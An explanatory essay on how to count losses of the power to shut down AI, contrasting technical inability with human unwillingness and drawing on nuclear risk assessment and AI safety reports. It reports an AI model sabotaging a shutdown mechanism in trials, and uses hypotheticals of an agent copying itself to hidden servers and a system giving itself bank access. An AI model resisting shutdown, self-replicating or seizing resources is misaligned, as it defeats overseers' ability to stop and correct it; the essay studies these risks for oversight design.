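# Inability and unwillingness as two ways of losing the power to shut down AI

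## What the metric counts and how a stop can fail

In AI safety, loss of control means that one or more AI systems operate outside human control and people have no clear way to regain it. The power to shut a system down is part of that control, and people can still fall back on it when other safeguards have failed. They can lose this power in two ways. The first is inability, when no attempt to stop the system would work, perhaps because it has copied itself onto machines that nobody can find or does its damage faster than anyone can respond. The second is unwillingness, when people could stop the system but don't. A company may depend on the system for its income, a rival may be waiting to pull ahead, a government may fear political backlash, or several parties may each hold part of the power to stop it and none will act alone.

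California's Senate Bill 53 lists loss of control among the critical safety incidents that developers of the most advanced AI must identify and report, and a bill that two US senators introduced would have the Department of Energy evaluate its likelihood, according to Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research. Estimating that likelihood requires deciding what counts as loss of control, and existing definitions differ on whether to include unwillingness to shut an AI down.

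### Counting a state that comes before the harm

Engineers in older industries also have to quantify the risk of accidents that almost never happen. They usually use probabilistic risk assessment (PRA). According to *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025), PRA gained prominence during the Apollo space programme, and nuclear power and chemical manufacturing also adopted it. Nuclear power offers the clearest model. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, a public fact sheet from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), starts from three questions: what can go wrong, how often, and with what consequences. The NRC's *Level 3 PRA Project* page explains that modern assessments add a fourth question, about how confident the analysts are in their answers.

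An analyst first specifies the hazard, meaning the outcome to prevent, and then lists the initiating events that could lead to it. An initiating event is a disturbance the plant has to respond to, such as a break in a pipe carrying coolant to the reactor. The analyst draws an event tree from each initiating event. The tree forks at every safety system that should respond, with one branch for success and one for failure, until each path reaches either a safe recovery or damage to the reactor core (NRC glossary, *Event tree*). The operators' actions also help determine which path an accident takes, as the NRC notes in a longer account of the method. The condition at the end of a path is its end state, where the model stops and counts an event.

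In an example with invented figures, a coolant pipe breaks once in 1,000 years of operation, the emergency cooling fails in one such break out of 100, and the operators then fail to start a backup pump one time in ten. Multiplying these figures gives one core damage event by that path in a million years. The analyst does the same calculation for every path that ends in core damage and adds the results. The sum is the core damage frequency, the expected number of such events per year for a reactor designed and operated that way.

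Engineers count core damage, even though it does not by itself hurt anyone outside the plant, because the core is the first physical barrier between radioactivity and the public. An older edition of the NRC's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* gives this reason in passing. Core damage is also much easier to define than the harm, because damaged fuel is a physical condition that an inspector can confirm. Deaths depend on the wind, how many people live nearby and how quickly they leave, none of which a reactor designer controls.

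Another nuclear measure, large early release frequency, is one stage closer to the harm. It counts accidents in which a large amount of radioactive material escapes the containment building before people nearby have had time to get away. In the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, about half of the core melted, but the containment building held back nearly all of the radioactive material. An accident like that counts towards core damage frequency but not large early release frequency. A measure with an end state nearer to the harm is closer to what the public cares about, but it depends on more conditions that are hard to predict.

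The counterpart for AI is a loss-of-shutdown metric, the expected number of times per year that people permanently lose the ability to correct or shut down an AI system. The metric would count every such loss, even if the system went on to do little damage. Gruetzemacher (2026) notes in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, a framework for handling such emergencies, that cases in which people cannot regain control will vary in severity and need not end in catastrophe.

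The analogy with reactors has limits. A neural network does not divide into parts with known failure rates, like pumps and valves, and an AI system may fail in ways that no analyst drew on the tree. Wisakanto and colleagues therefore recommend estimates in coarse bands, such as orders of magnitude, over exact probabilities. The end state is also harder to observe, because unless somebody tried to stop a system, there is no direct evidence of whether people could have stopped it. A metric that counts such cases needs a rule for deciding whether a stop was possible, and that rule requires some account of what a stop consists of.

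### The six steps of a shutdown

To shut down an AI system, people have to notice a problem, judge that it calls for a stop, have the authority to order one, give the order, have it carried out, and keep the system stopped afterwards. This list is more detailed than those in the literature. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) describes control as a loop of three functions: sensing, decision-making and intervention. Gruetzemacher uses detection, verification, response and recovery, which is close to the sequence cybersecurity teams follow after a break-in. Neither scheme separates the judgement, the authority and the order, which is where unwillingness mostly arises. A manager who is convinced that a system is dangerous may lack the authority to stop it, or may have that authority and never use it.

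Keeping the system stopped is a separate step because a stop can be reversed. Gruetzemacher separates containment, which arrests the incident, from neutralisation, which removes the threat, and warns that relaxing containment before neutralisation is complete puts everyone back where they started. A contained system might have left dormant copies on other devices, or might persuade someone to let it run again.

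Every step can fail in either way:

| Step | How inability looks | How unwillingness looks |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the problem | The system hides its behaviour until it is too late to act | Warnings arrive, and nobody follows them up because an inquiry would delay a product |
| Judge that a stop is needed | Events outrun any human judgement | Managers accept the evidence and raise the bar for acting on it |
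| Hold the authority | The system runs where nobody who could stop it has any reach | Several parties must agree, and none will go first |
| Give the order | The system controls the channel for commands | The person in charge holds the order back |
| Have it carried out | The system blocks the command, or copies run on elsewhere | A supplier declines to cut off a paying customer |
| Keep the system stopped | Hidden copies restart | The owner switches it back on to recover lost sales |

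Some entries in the right-hand column describe familiar conduct. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), an international statement of research priorities, says that a company that discovers worrying behaviour in its own system might escalate the matter quickly, or might downplay it to focus on other priorities. It also reports that some AI companies have recently revised their safety frameworks when their systems crossed earlier risk thresholds. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a RAND study, found no clear thresholds for when an incident should trigger an emergency response. When a threshold is missing or can be moved, a refusal to stop a dangerous system is hard to tell apart from an honest difference of judgement, though this doesn't prove that anyone would refuse.

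### One test for both kinds

The stop window is the time in which a stop would still prevent the outcome people want to avoid. An effective stop is an action that would halt the system and keep it halted if the people able to take it did so in time.

Whether a failed stop counts as inability or unwillingness depends on whether the system would have stopped in time if everyone able to act had acted. If it would not have, the case is one of inability, because no effective stop existed within the stop window. If it would have, an effective stop existed, and the case is one of unwillingness when people did not make that stop because of economic dependence, competition, political consequences or divided authority.

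In one hypothetical case, a company runs an AI agent in its own data centre, and overnight the agent copies itself to servers rented under false names in several countries. Engineers discover this in the morning and cut the power to the data centre within minutes, but the copies keep running and nobody can trace them. This is inability, because everyone who could act did so and the system still did not stop.

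Suppose an electricity supplier lets an AI system balance its grid, and the system starts to make errors that could black out a city. Engineers test a switch every month that returns control to human staff, but running the grid by hand is expensive, so the managers decide to wait for the next software update. Nine days later, the city loses power. This is unwillingness, because the system would have stopped if the managers had used the switch.

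People are "able to act" only if they can notice that there is something to act on. If the agent in the data centre had hidden its copying so well that nobody could have noticed within the stop window, the case would still count as inability, even if a working switch was within reach. If instead an alarm rang and the staff misread it in good faith, an effective stop existed, but none of the four causes explains why they did not stop the agent. An analyst would do better to record this separately as an error than to force it into either class.

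The word "everyone" matters most for divided authority, where several parties share the power to stop a system and none of them can or will act alone. Each can truthfully say that it could not have stopped the system, but together they could have, so the test counts the case as unwillingness. Ordinary language tends to describe such cases as inability. Gruetzemacher writes of people who have grown overdependent on AI systems and are "unable to collectively decide to shut them off", and Chin and colleagues list a group that cannot come together to choose its goals among the ways of losing control. Both descriptions are reasonable, but a stop would work in the situations they describe.

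The test does not count the harm or expense a stop causes, so a stop that leaves hospitals without power is still effective. Whether anyone should have made that stop depends on a separate standard for when a stop is warranted. Without that standard, every ordinary decision to keep using AI would look like a failure.

The answer also depends on whose power to stop is in question. Suppose a hospital uses a diagnostic model that a developer runs on its own computers. The hospital, as operator, can stop using the model but cannot halt it for other customers, whereas the developer can. If the hospital asks for a general halt and the developer refuses for commercial reasons, the operator is unable to stop the model and the developer is unwilling. If the developer has instead released the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, for anyone to download, each operator can switch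 off its own copy but the developer cannot recall any of them. A state may be able to stop more than either, by ordering data centres to close or cutting their electricity. Chin and colleagues note more generally that control is always relative to who holds it and at what level.

Fewer failures count as inability if we include more people who might act or harsher measures they might take. The most drastic responses in Gruetzemacher's framework include shutting down power supplies and production, and accepting catastrophic collateral damage to prevent something worse. If those count as stops, people could have stopped almost any system that still draws its electricity from a grid, and nearly every failure to do so counts as unwillingness. An estimate of inability or unwillingness therefore means little unless its maker states which parties and measures it assumes.

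### What existing definitions cover

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary tool that helps companies comply with the AI Act. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the Code defines loss of control as the danger of people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". It lists possible causes, including misalignment with human intent, self-replication, deception, resistance to changes of goal and power-seeking, each of which is a trait or an activity of the model. The list does not mention economic dependence, competition or the political consequences of a shutdown, and a company that chooses to keep a dangerous model running has not lost an ability in the plain sense of the words. The definition therefore most naturally covers only inability, although a reader could argue that it also covers unwillingness, because the list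 is open-ended and another appendix treats the level of human oversight as a possible source of systemic risk.

The Code's wording is very broad in another respect. Stix and colleagues observe that, read literally, an operator has lost the ability to "reliably direct" a model when a coding system wipes a production database against explicit instructions, as one did in 2025. They doubt that the drafters meant to include such cases, because a risk is systemic under the Code only if its effects are large enough to matter to the whole EU market.

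The first edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, a scientific review that more than 100 experts helped to guide, defined loss of control differently in January 2025. Its definition required that AI systems operate outside anyone's control with "no clear path to regaining control". Stix and colleagues pointed out that this wording doesn't settle whether the term covers cases where people might still be able to regain control, but only with extreme difficulty and at great cost. In such cases a path exists, though few would call it clear.

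In the second edition's section on loss of control, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) now include cases where regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". The glossary keeps the old phrase about no clear path, which leaves it unclear whether the costly cases count. The newer wording is also broader than the loss-of-shutdown metric, which counts only losses beyond recovery.

Bengio and colleagues use a footnote to limit the section to "active" loss of control, which excludes most cases of unwillingness, even though the definition covers extreme cost and cost is a common reason for not stopping. They set aside "passive" loss of control, in which widespread reliance on AI for decisions and other important functions undermines human control, and cover part of it in a chapter on human autonomy. Gruetzemacher adopts the 2026 definition word for word but counts overdependence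 and the failure to decide together as extremely costly cases, and so includes much of the unwillingness that Bengio and colleagues leave out.

Somani and colleagues define loss of control as a situation in which human oversight "fails to adequately constrain" an autonomous, general-purpose AI. This wording covers both an overseer who cannot act and one who will not. But the definition also requires unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences, so it counts events later than a measure modelled on core damage would.

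Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research sorted loss-of-control events by degree. They reviewed 130 works, found 40 scenarios that matched at least one of four published definitions, and kept the 12 whose economic damage they could estimate. The lowest degree, deviation, covers limited harm that people can contain easily, below a threshold of about $1.4 billion that the group adapted from a US government risk assessment. Bounded loss of control causes great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. Strict loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible. The group classed eight of the 12 scenarios as bounded and the other four, all of human extinction, as strict. The bounded degree therefore covers the case that the first Safety Report left open, in which containment is costly but possible.

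These degrees do not separate inability from unwillingness. They are based on severity and persistence, which is how hard the harm is to interrupt. Stix and colleagues list missing technical knowledge, scarce resources and coordination failures among the hindrances to interrupting it, so a group's failure to agree raises an event's persistence just as an engineer's failure to find a way to stop it does. In the published graph, persistence adds no independent information, because Stix and colleagues used the same economic estimate for both axes. The study did not cover gradual human disempowerment, where unwillingness would probably matter most.

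The Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* on its five-level severity scale puts more weight on inability than on unwillingness. The question that separates the third level from the fourth is "theoretically, can it be reversed?" By that criterion, an event stays at the third level indefinitely if a working switch exists, even if nobody will ever use it.

Singapore's wording comes closest to covering unwillingness. The Singapore AI Safety Institute keeps the phrase about no clear path to regaining control, but explicitly includes cases of "passively ceding control" as well as those in which AI systems undermine control in pursuit of their own goals. It adds that control could be lost through deliberate human decisions to release highly autonomous systems, or through gradual changes that give AI more economic, cultural and governmental influence. Even this does not quite describe the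 managers of the electricity supplier, who looked at the evidence and actively decided to wait while they still had a clear, short path back to control.

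## The case for counting only technical inability

A loss-of-shutdown metric could count only technical inability, meaning events in which no effective stop existed within the stop window. It would then include the case of the company whose agent copied itself to rented servers, but not that of the electricity supplier whose managers put off using a working switch. This is close to the ordinary meaning of losing control, since people don't say that a driver who chooses to speed has lost control of the car.

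### Choosing to keep a system running

People who can stop a system and decide not to are still directing what happens. The electricity managers chose badly, but a bad decision needs a different remedy from a broken switch. Chin and colleagues' definition of control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them supports this view. They consider choosing what to do as important as being able to do it. By their definition, a company that keeps a profitable system running is in control, because it has chosen a goal and is achieving it.

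The same definition also limits the argument. Chin and colleagues count people as losing control when they cannot change their goals or when indecision paralyses them. If every party wants a stop but divided authority prevents it, nobody chose that result, so it is hard to call it an exercise of control.

*AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), a report from the Institute for Security and Technology, draws a related distinction. People lose control *of* AI when a system gets past its safeguards, for instance by replicating itself. They lose control *to* AI when they surrender it gradually, through "a societal choice or a structural inevitability". A defender of the technical view can fairly say that a society making such a choice is still in control, while an outcome that nobody could have avoided is not a choice.

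### What a drill can measure

An operator can test a shutdown by cutting a system's access without warning, timing how long it takes to halt and searching for surviving copies. Each successful test lowers the highest plausible failure rate. Researchers can similarly test whether a model itself resists shutdown. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe trials by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs.

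Willingness is much harder to test. Managers who agree to a stop during an exercise lose little, so their agreement is weak evidence of what they would do with a year's revenue at stake. Stix and colleagues have already left human disempowerment out of their research, citing uncertainty.

The evidence on inability is also weaker than the argument makes it seem. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) graded 19 studies of properties that could help an AI system escape control, such as strategic deception and autonomous replication. The studies covered models available up to mid-2025. None scored high on external validity, the degree to which a result carries over to real use, and the two studies of autonomous replication had conflicting results. Realistic tests of the most dangerous properties may be impossible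 to run responsibly.

Shutdown drills have a similar weakness, since a system that cooperates in a drill might resist a real stop. Inability is still easier to measure than unwillingness, because engineers can repeat a drill many times but can't repeat a political crisis to test whether people would be willing to shut a system down.

### Repairs and disputes

Engineers can act on an estimate of technical inability. If most of the estimated risk comes from hidden copies, a developer can restrict where its models are able to run, and if most comes from slow detection, it can improve its monitoring. Gruetzemacher proposes hardware that runs autonomous systems only with cryptographic authorisation, and physical controls that let people shut down energy infrastructure quickly. Such measures could let people regain control in an emergency where they otherwise could not, though at extreme cost.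 Lawmakers can also turn a technical aim into a rule, such as the AI Kill Switch Act's duty to keep a shutdown capability.

A figure that included unwillingness might rise because a market had become more competitive, even though the equipment had not changed. Engineers could not tell from the total whether they had anything to repair.

However, engineering can also reduce unwillingness. Gruetzemacher recommends more resilient supplies of food, medicine and power, partly because officials are more likely to authorise an emergency shutdown if they expect the damage to be manageable. A technical-only metric would not count that work.

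Including unwillingness would also make the figure harder to agree on. An analyst would have to say that a particular company or government should have stopped a system and did not. A company might reply that the evidence was weak, and a government might reply that hospitals depended on the system. Both might hold records that the analyst needs. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (Sornette, Maillart and Kröger, 2018) describes nuclear risk assessment as mainly a platform for technical exchanges, including those between regulators and industry. An AI metric would be less useful for such exchanges if companies saw it as a verdict on their leaders.

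A metric that counts only technical inability would not end these disputes, and it would create an odd incentive. A company whose system had done serious damage could keep the event out of the count by proving that it had a working off switch and decided not to use it.

### Definitions that lean towards inability

Several published definitions leave out human reluctance, although they set the scope of a law or a study and do not argue about what a frequency metric should count. The definition closest to technical inability is in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026), which concerns AI that developers use inside their own companies. It defines loss of control as a state in which people can no longer reliably "constrain, audit, reverse, or halt" the changes AI makes in time to prevent serious harm. This includes both people's inability to stop the changes and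 the stop window.

The EU Code's phrase about "losing the ability" to direct, modify or shut down a model also gives some support to counting only technical inability. So does the US Senate bill on evaluating loss of control. The seven conditions in its definition, which Stix and colleagues quote, are all behaviours of the AI system, from disobeying instructions to subverting shutdown mechanisms. Uuk and colleagues study only systems that resist human oversight and exclude cases in which people hand over decisions. They chose this focus because a system that resists correction is harder to recover from than one that is merely unpredictable.

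None of these behaviours is the same as inability, because a system can disobey its operator and still be easy to switch off. The bill would count some cases that a technical-only metric would leave out.

The Institute for Security and Technology also defines loss of control by ability, as a situation in which the operator is "no longer able to prevent, constrain, or revert" unwanted outcomes. The institute's severity scale has five warning levels above a baseline, and Tkeshelashvili and colleagues base them on seven warning signs: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, unauthorised acquisition of resources, pursuit of unintended goals, and gradual drift in behaviour.

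| Level | Main criteria |
|---|---|
| 0, baseline | No warning signs in research, testing or real use |
| 1, low | Signs appear only in research or controlled tests |
| 2, medium | Isolated incidents occur in real use, or several studies find the same sign |
| 3, high | Incidents form a consistent pattern, or one system shows two or more signs |
| 4, severe | Incidents are widespread and harm is measurable; one case may combine three or more signs, with evidence of concealment |
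| 5, emergency | Control mechanisms are fundamentally compromised, and corrective measures do not work |

The criteria cover how AI systems behave, how much harm results and whether corrective measures work, but not whether people are willing to use those measures.

The step from Level 3 to Level 4 is less purely technical than it first appears. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* describes it as a test of whether the situation can in theory be reversed, but on the published scale, systems above Level 3 "cannot be restored to safe states without destructive measures". Suppose people could halt a system only by cutting off a whole region's electricity. This is reversible in theory, which suggests Level 3, but if "destructive" includes damage to the region, it belongs at Level 4. A technical-only metric would not count this case, because people could still stop the system, however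 much harm that did. The published wording therefore allows the harm from a shutdown to affect the level, and that harm is one of the main reasons people hold back.

### Human inaction in core damage frequency

Engineers estimating core damage frequency count a melted core whether the pumps broke or the operators never started them. The measure is therefore not a precedent for a purely technical metric, even though core damage is a physical condition.

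In a pressurised-water reactor, steam generators normally carry heat away from the core. If they run short of water and nobody can restore the supply, operators can still cool the core by "feed and bleed", which means pumping water directly into the reactor system and opening relief valves to let the heat out. *Base Standardized Plant Analysis Risk (SPAR) Model Human Failure Event Application*, by Hunter, Pan and colleagues, examines the event in which operators fail to start feed and bleed before core damage. All of the NRC's standard risk models for these reactors include this event as a human failure, with a probability of 0.02 in most scenarios.

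*Review of Findings for Human Error Contribution to Risk in Operating Events* (2001), a study of US nuclear plants, cites an earlier review in which failure to start feed and bleed contributed between 1 and 10 per cent of core damage frequency, with an average of 4 per cent. In some plants, a single human action played a part in as much as 40 per cent. Leaving out human inaction would make the plants look safer than they are, so the nuclear precedent does not support a metric that excludes it.

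The precedent is less clear about deliberate refusal. Hunter and colleagues re-estimated the probability that operators would fail at feed-and-bleed cooling, using a newer method that covers whether they detect the problem, understand it, decide to act, carry out the action and coordinate with other teams. Assuming that operators would have at least 20 minutes for a task that takes about five, they arrived at 0.004. They left out the decision step because the written procedure requires operators to start the cooling once they understand the situation. But they acknowledged that operators might still hesitate while trying to restore the backup water supply to the steam generators, and that allowing for this could raise the estimate to 0.02, with hesitation accounting for most of the risk.

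Nuclear analysts have often left such decisions out. Sornette and colleagues observe that the standard method includes "unintentional failures only" and assumes a sound safety culture. *INTENT* (Gertman, Blackman and colleagues, 1992) attributes the omission of decision-based errors to a lack of data and the difficulty of imagining them in advance. It concludes that most analysts seriously underestimated the human contribution to system failures.

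To fill the gap, Gertman and colleagues had seven specialists estimate the probabilities of 20 such errors under the best and worst working conditions. For staff who circumvent a procedure despite potentially catastrophic consequences, the estimates ranged from 0.00006 to 0.075, a 1,250-fold difference. Such a wide range supports the claim that estimates of willingness are largely guesswork. But Gertman and colleagues treated the missing data as a problem to fix and did not conclude that these errors were not part of the risk.

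### Written procedures and open decisions

Defenders of the technical view can reply that reactor operators are a poor model for company boards and governments. Operators are licensed, train for emergencies and follow written procedures. One procedure requires them to start feed and bleed immediately when the water in the steam generators falls below a set level, so an analyst can say exactly what the operators should have done. A government or company usually has no such instruction for deciding whether to stop an AI system, and reasonable people might disagree about what it should do.

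This reply is convincing about estimation. Hunter and colleagues could set the decision step aside only because the procedure already specified what the operators should do. Anyone estimating unwillingness to stop an AI system would need a probability for the decision itself, which error rates from control rooms do not provide. They would also need a standard for when a stop is warranted, which the written procedure provides in a reactor.

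The reply is weaker as a reason to leave human inaction out of the metric. Procedures help analysts estimate how often operators will fail, but they are not part of the definition of core damage. If a core melted after a delay that the rules allowed, engineers would still count it as core damage. Nuclear companies make decisions that no emergency procedure settles, such as when the owner of the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio negotiated a later date for a safety shutdown. The 2001 study of US plants included failures to correct known problems among the human errors that contributed to risk. AI developers could adopt written procedures for stopping their systems, which would make their decisions more like those of reactor operators.

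The nuclear precedent still does not justify counting every case of unwillingness. Operators who hesitate for ten minutes and then start the pumps in time add nothing to core damage frequency, because the core survives. If managers delay stopping an AI system until it has copied itself beyond anyone's reach, the loss is permanent, and by the nuclear example the case should count even though they could have stopped the system earlier. But nuclear practice gives no reason to count a case where managers keep a dangerous system running for years and the switch still works, because nothing equivalent to core damage has happened.

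## The case for counting unwillingness too

A shutdown switch protects the public only if someone is willing to use it. When the electricity supplier's managers waited nine days and the city lost power, the residents were no better off than if the switch had failed. If a loss-of-shutdown metric left out such cases, a government could take a low figure as proof that people had AI under control, even if nobody was prepared to stop it.

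The metric requires the loss to be beyond recovery, which is a problem for this argument because the supplier could still have switched the AI system off after the blackout. Defenders can answer that the stop window had closed by then, so people had permanently lost their chance to prevent the blackout. This reading of the requirement is looser than the comparison with core damage allows, since the supplier never lost its power over the system. Anyone who counts unwillingness on this basis should state that they are using the looser reading.

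### A working switch and someone to use it

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes technical from institutional control. Technical control is people's ability to monitor, constrain or stop an AI system. Institutional control requires identifiable people with the information, authority, independence and time to decide when to do so. It depends on technical control, because an order to stop a system achieves nothing if the system can't be stopped. But being able to stop a system gives little protection unless someone is in a position to order it.

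Anthropic and Microsoft have both published rules that forbid their models to resist shutdown. Rosenbacke and colleagues call this the right rule for the machine, but note that it leaves open who has the power to shut the model down and who is accountable for not using it. Their definition of control includes accountability for failing to act, so by that definition people can lack control over a perfectly obedient system.

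Institutional control covers more than willingness. Managers who receive a warning too late to act on it lack institutional control, but their case is one of inability because no effective stop existed within the stop window. Independence is closer to willingness, because a manager whose bonus depends on a product launch has a reason to hold back from ordering a stop. The distinction doesn't show how often people hold back. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue mostly by analogy with banking, aviation and other fields, and three of the four disclose that they work on tools for the kind of decision review they recommend.

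Chin and colleagues, whose definition of control seemed to support the technical view, also give an example that supports counting unwillingness. A heating system has enough power to warm a room in cold weather, but someone has capped its output to save fuel, so the room stays cold. They count this as a way of losing control. A company is in a similar position if it wants to keep the public safe and could stop a dangerous system, but rules out the expense.

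### How a hazard analysis treats a missing stop

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method used by safety engineers, includes unwillingness without any special provision for it. STPA treats accidents as failures to keep a system within safe limits, and these failures can happen even when every component works as designed. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to AI.

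The analyst first names the losses to prevent and the hazards, or dangerous states, that could lead to them. The analyst then draws the system as a loop in which a controller, such as a human operator, sends commands to a process and receives information back. Each command is checked for four ways it could be unsafe: the controller fails to give it when it is necessary, gives it when it is unnecessary, gives it at the wrong time, or keeps it in force for the wrong length of time. The analyst looks for causes only after this check.

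This order matters for shutdown. If safety requires a stop and the operator gives no command, the analyst records an unsafe control action, whatever the reason. The operator may have trusted a false reading, misunderstood the AI system, or understood it well and preferred to keep it running. These are different causes of the same hazard, so a complete list includes all of them.

Barrett and colleagues list unwillingness due to dependence among the causes. In this scenario, people recognise that they should take a system offline or restrict it but don't, perhaps because they need the revenue, essential services rely on the system, or powerful investors resist. The dependence can also be psychological, as when people who have staked money and reputation on a project are reluctant to admit its problems. In another scenario, regulators or companies relax their safety rules after a period without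 accidents, although they may only have been lucky.

The worked example is an imaginary intelligence agency that uses an AI agent to read suspects' chats and flag bomb plots. Human supervisors can modify the agent or take it out of service. In one scenario, they have become so dependent on it that they keep using its results despite its mistakes. In another, they cannot work out which terms the agent should look for. In the analysis, both count as "control action not provided", although only the first involves unwillingness.

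STPA supports including unwillingness among the causes of lost control, but it identifies hazards without estimating how often they occur. Barrett and colleagues also study only the operator's control loop. They leave out the layers of management and regulation above it, where people would make many of the decisions about stopping a major AI system.

### Control that people give away

Some writers expect unwillingness to grow as societies rely more on AI. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, a paper on AI and national security, call one form of this "erosion of control". Companies that let AI guide their decisions outpace those that don't, so the others follow. Business then moves too fast for people to manage, and companies need more AI to keep up. Eventually essential services depend on these systems, much as they now depend on the power grid, and a shutdown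 would destroy people's livelihoods. People give up authority without intending to, through a series of small decisions that each save time or money.

A switch could keep working throughout this process even as the harm from using it grew. Dependence can also turn unwillingness into inability if people lose the skills to take over the AI's work. Hendrycks and colleagues expect competition between states to have a similar effect, because officials might accept a double-digit chance of losing control if they thought the alternative was falling behind a rival.

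Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, describe the same problem within a single organisation. The organisation may keep its legal authority over a system and physical access to it, but find it increasingly hard to intervene because it has no workable alternative. They count dependence and independent fallbacks among six factors that determine how well people can intervene, alongside technical ones such as the ability to isolate a component. They don't think the decline is inevitable, since an organisation can keep human expertise and practise switching to a backup.

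*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) extends the argument to whole societies. Economies and governments serve people partly because they need people's work, taxes and cooperation. If AI replaces that contribution, institutions have less reason to respond to what people want. The closest existing parallel is a state that lives on oil revenue and can be less responsive to its citizens. Elections might continue, and politicians might still make the formal decisions while relying on AI systems to tell them which laws to pass and even what the law is. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this loss of influence could become effectively irreversible even if no AI system tries to seize power.

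If Kulveit and colleagues are right, a metric limited to technical inability would miss one of the largest risks from AI. But gradual disempowerment is hard to count in events per year, because it has no obvious date and there may be no single system whose shutdown would reverse it. They suggest tracking indicators such as the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, but leave open where the tipping points lie. Their argument is based more on incentives than on observed losses. They report that labour's share of US output had stayed at around 60 per cent for more than a century, so that measure did not yet show AI displacing human work.

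The *International AI Safety Report* sets aside "passive" loss of control, in which people stop exercising meaningful oversight. This category is broader than unwillingness, because it includes both managers who refuse to stop a system and people who have stopped checking what it does. If they stopped checking because it was expensive, economic dependence explains why they didn't stop the system, and the case counts as unwillingness. If they trusted the system in good faith, an analyst should classify the case as an error.

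### Sound decisions that would look like failures

The strongest objection to counting unwillingness is that most people who keep an AI system running are right to do so. A hospital might use a model that finds more tumours than its doctors but misses a few that they would have caught. Stopping the model would have prevented some deaths, but the hospital depends on it and so keeps it running. Without a further condition, the metric would count this as a failure. It would also count a parliament's vote to keep an AI system after hearing evidence and debating the risks.

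The total would then rise as people found more uses for AI, even if everyone behaved responsibly. Counting this way could also push organisations towards needless shutdowns, which are unsafe under STPA too. STPA avoids the problem by covering only the commands needed to keep a system within limits the analyst has already set. People often disagree about those limits for AI. Barrett and colleagues note that governments, companies and civil society may not agree on common safety rules even when they all think some are needed.

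The metric therefore needs to count a refusal to stop an AI only when stopping it was warranted under a stated standard. The standard could be that the people responsible judged the stop necessary, that events met a trigger agreed in advance, or that an independent review later found the stop necessary.

### One case under three standards

Suppose a national health service uses an AI system to order medicines for its hospitals. Staff can take over the ordering within a day, but some treatments would be delayed. The service has a rule to suspend the system if more than 20 orders in a week exceed the spending limits.

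One Monday, security staff report that the system has given itself access to the service's bank accounts. Only six orders have exceeded the limits that week. The director of operations suspects the report will force an expensive return to manual ordering, so she doesn't read it. Ten days later, the system empties the account that pays for insulin, and several hospitals run out. Staff then switch the system off without difficulty. A year later, an independent review concludes that the report gave clear grounds for stopping the system immediately.

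The table gives the result under each standard, first for these events and then for three variations.

| What happens | Judgement of those responsible | Trigger agreed in advance | Later review |
|---|---|---|---|
| The director leaves the report unread | Not warranted | Not warranted | Warranted |
| The director and the health minister agree in writing that the system must stop, but wait until after an election | Warranted | Not warranted | Warranted |
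| There is no security problem, but 25 orders exceed the limits because of a typing error, and the director keeps the system running | Not warranted | Warranted | Not warranted |
| Parliament debates the security report and votes to keep the system | Not warranted | Not warranted | Depends on whether reviewers defer to the vote |

#### The judgement of those responsible

If the metric relies on the judgement of the people in charge, an analyst doesn't have to second-guess them, and an organisation can hardly dispute a finding based on its own minutes. But the director who didn't read the report never made a judgement, so the metric would leave out her case while counting that of the director who read the report, agreed with it and then waited. Organisations would also have a reason not to put such judgements in writing.

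People who have staked their reputations on a system may be the least likely to conclude that it has to stop. The standard would also miss most of the erosion that Hendrycks and colleagues describe, because each step seems sensible to the people who take it.

Rosenbacke and colleagues recommend that organisations record every consequential decision, including any warning and the response to it. This record would show when a report went unread. The analyst would still need a rule for unanswered warnings. For example, a serious warning that nobody answers within a set time could count as a judgement that the stop was necessary.

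#### A trigger agreed in advance

A trigger works even if the director never opens her post. Stock exchanges use one when they halt trading after prices move by a fixed amount, and Rosenbacke and colleagues observe that this spares people from deciding in a panic. Hendrycks and colleagues give an older example of a limit set beforehand. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton set the highest acceptable risk of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million. Calculations suggested the real risk was lower, and the test went ahead.

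Outsiders can check a trigger quickly without knowing what anyone thought, but it covers only the dangers people foresaw when they wrote it. The health service had a rule about spending but none about access to bank accounts. The spending rule would also have stopped a safe system over a typing error.

Rosenbacke and colleagues acknowledge that rules only move discretion to the people who define the trigger and check whether events have met it. Those people could set the threshold so low that it interrupts safe work or so high that it misses danger. If every company wrote its own trigger, the company with the weakest one could have the best record. A metric based on this standard would need a common minimum, or at least a separate count of companies with no meaningful trigger.

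#### An independent review

A review can catch a report that nobody read, as well as a danger that no rule anticipated. For example, Chin and colleagues recount that after the space shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986, a commission found that NASA had ignored warnings about a seal while under pressure to launch more often.

But reviewers know how events turned out, which can make a reasonable decision look reckless. Rosenbacke and colleagues want them to judge the decision, not the outcome, by asking whether people disclosed the evidence, stated the uncertainty, answered the warning in writing and did not retaliate against the critic. If reviewers look only at results, people will choose whatever is easiest to defend, just as a surgeon judged only on death rates might refuse the sickest patients.

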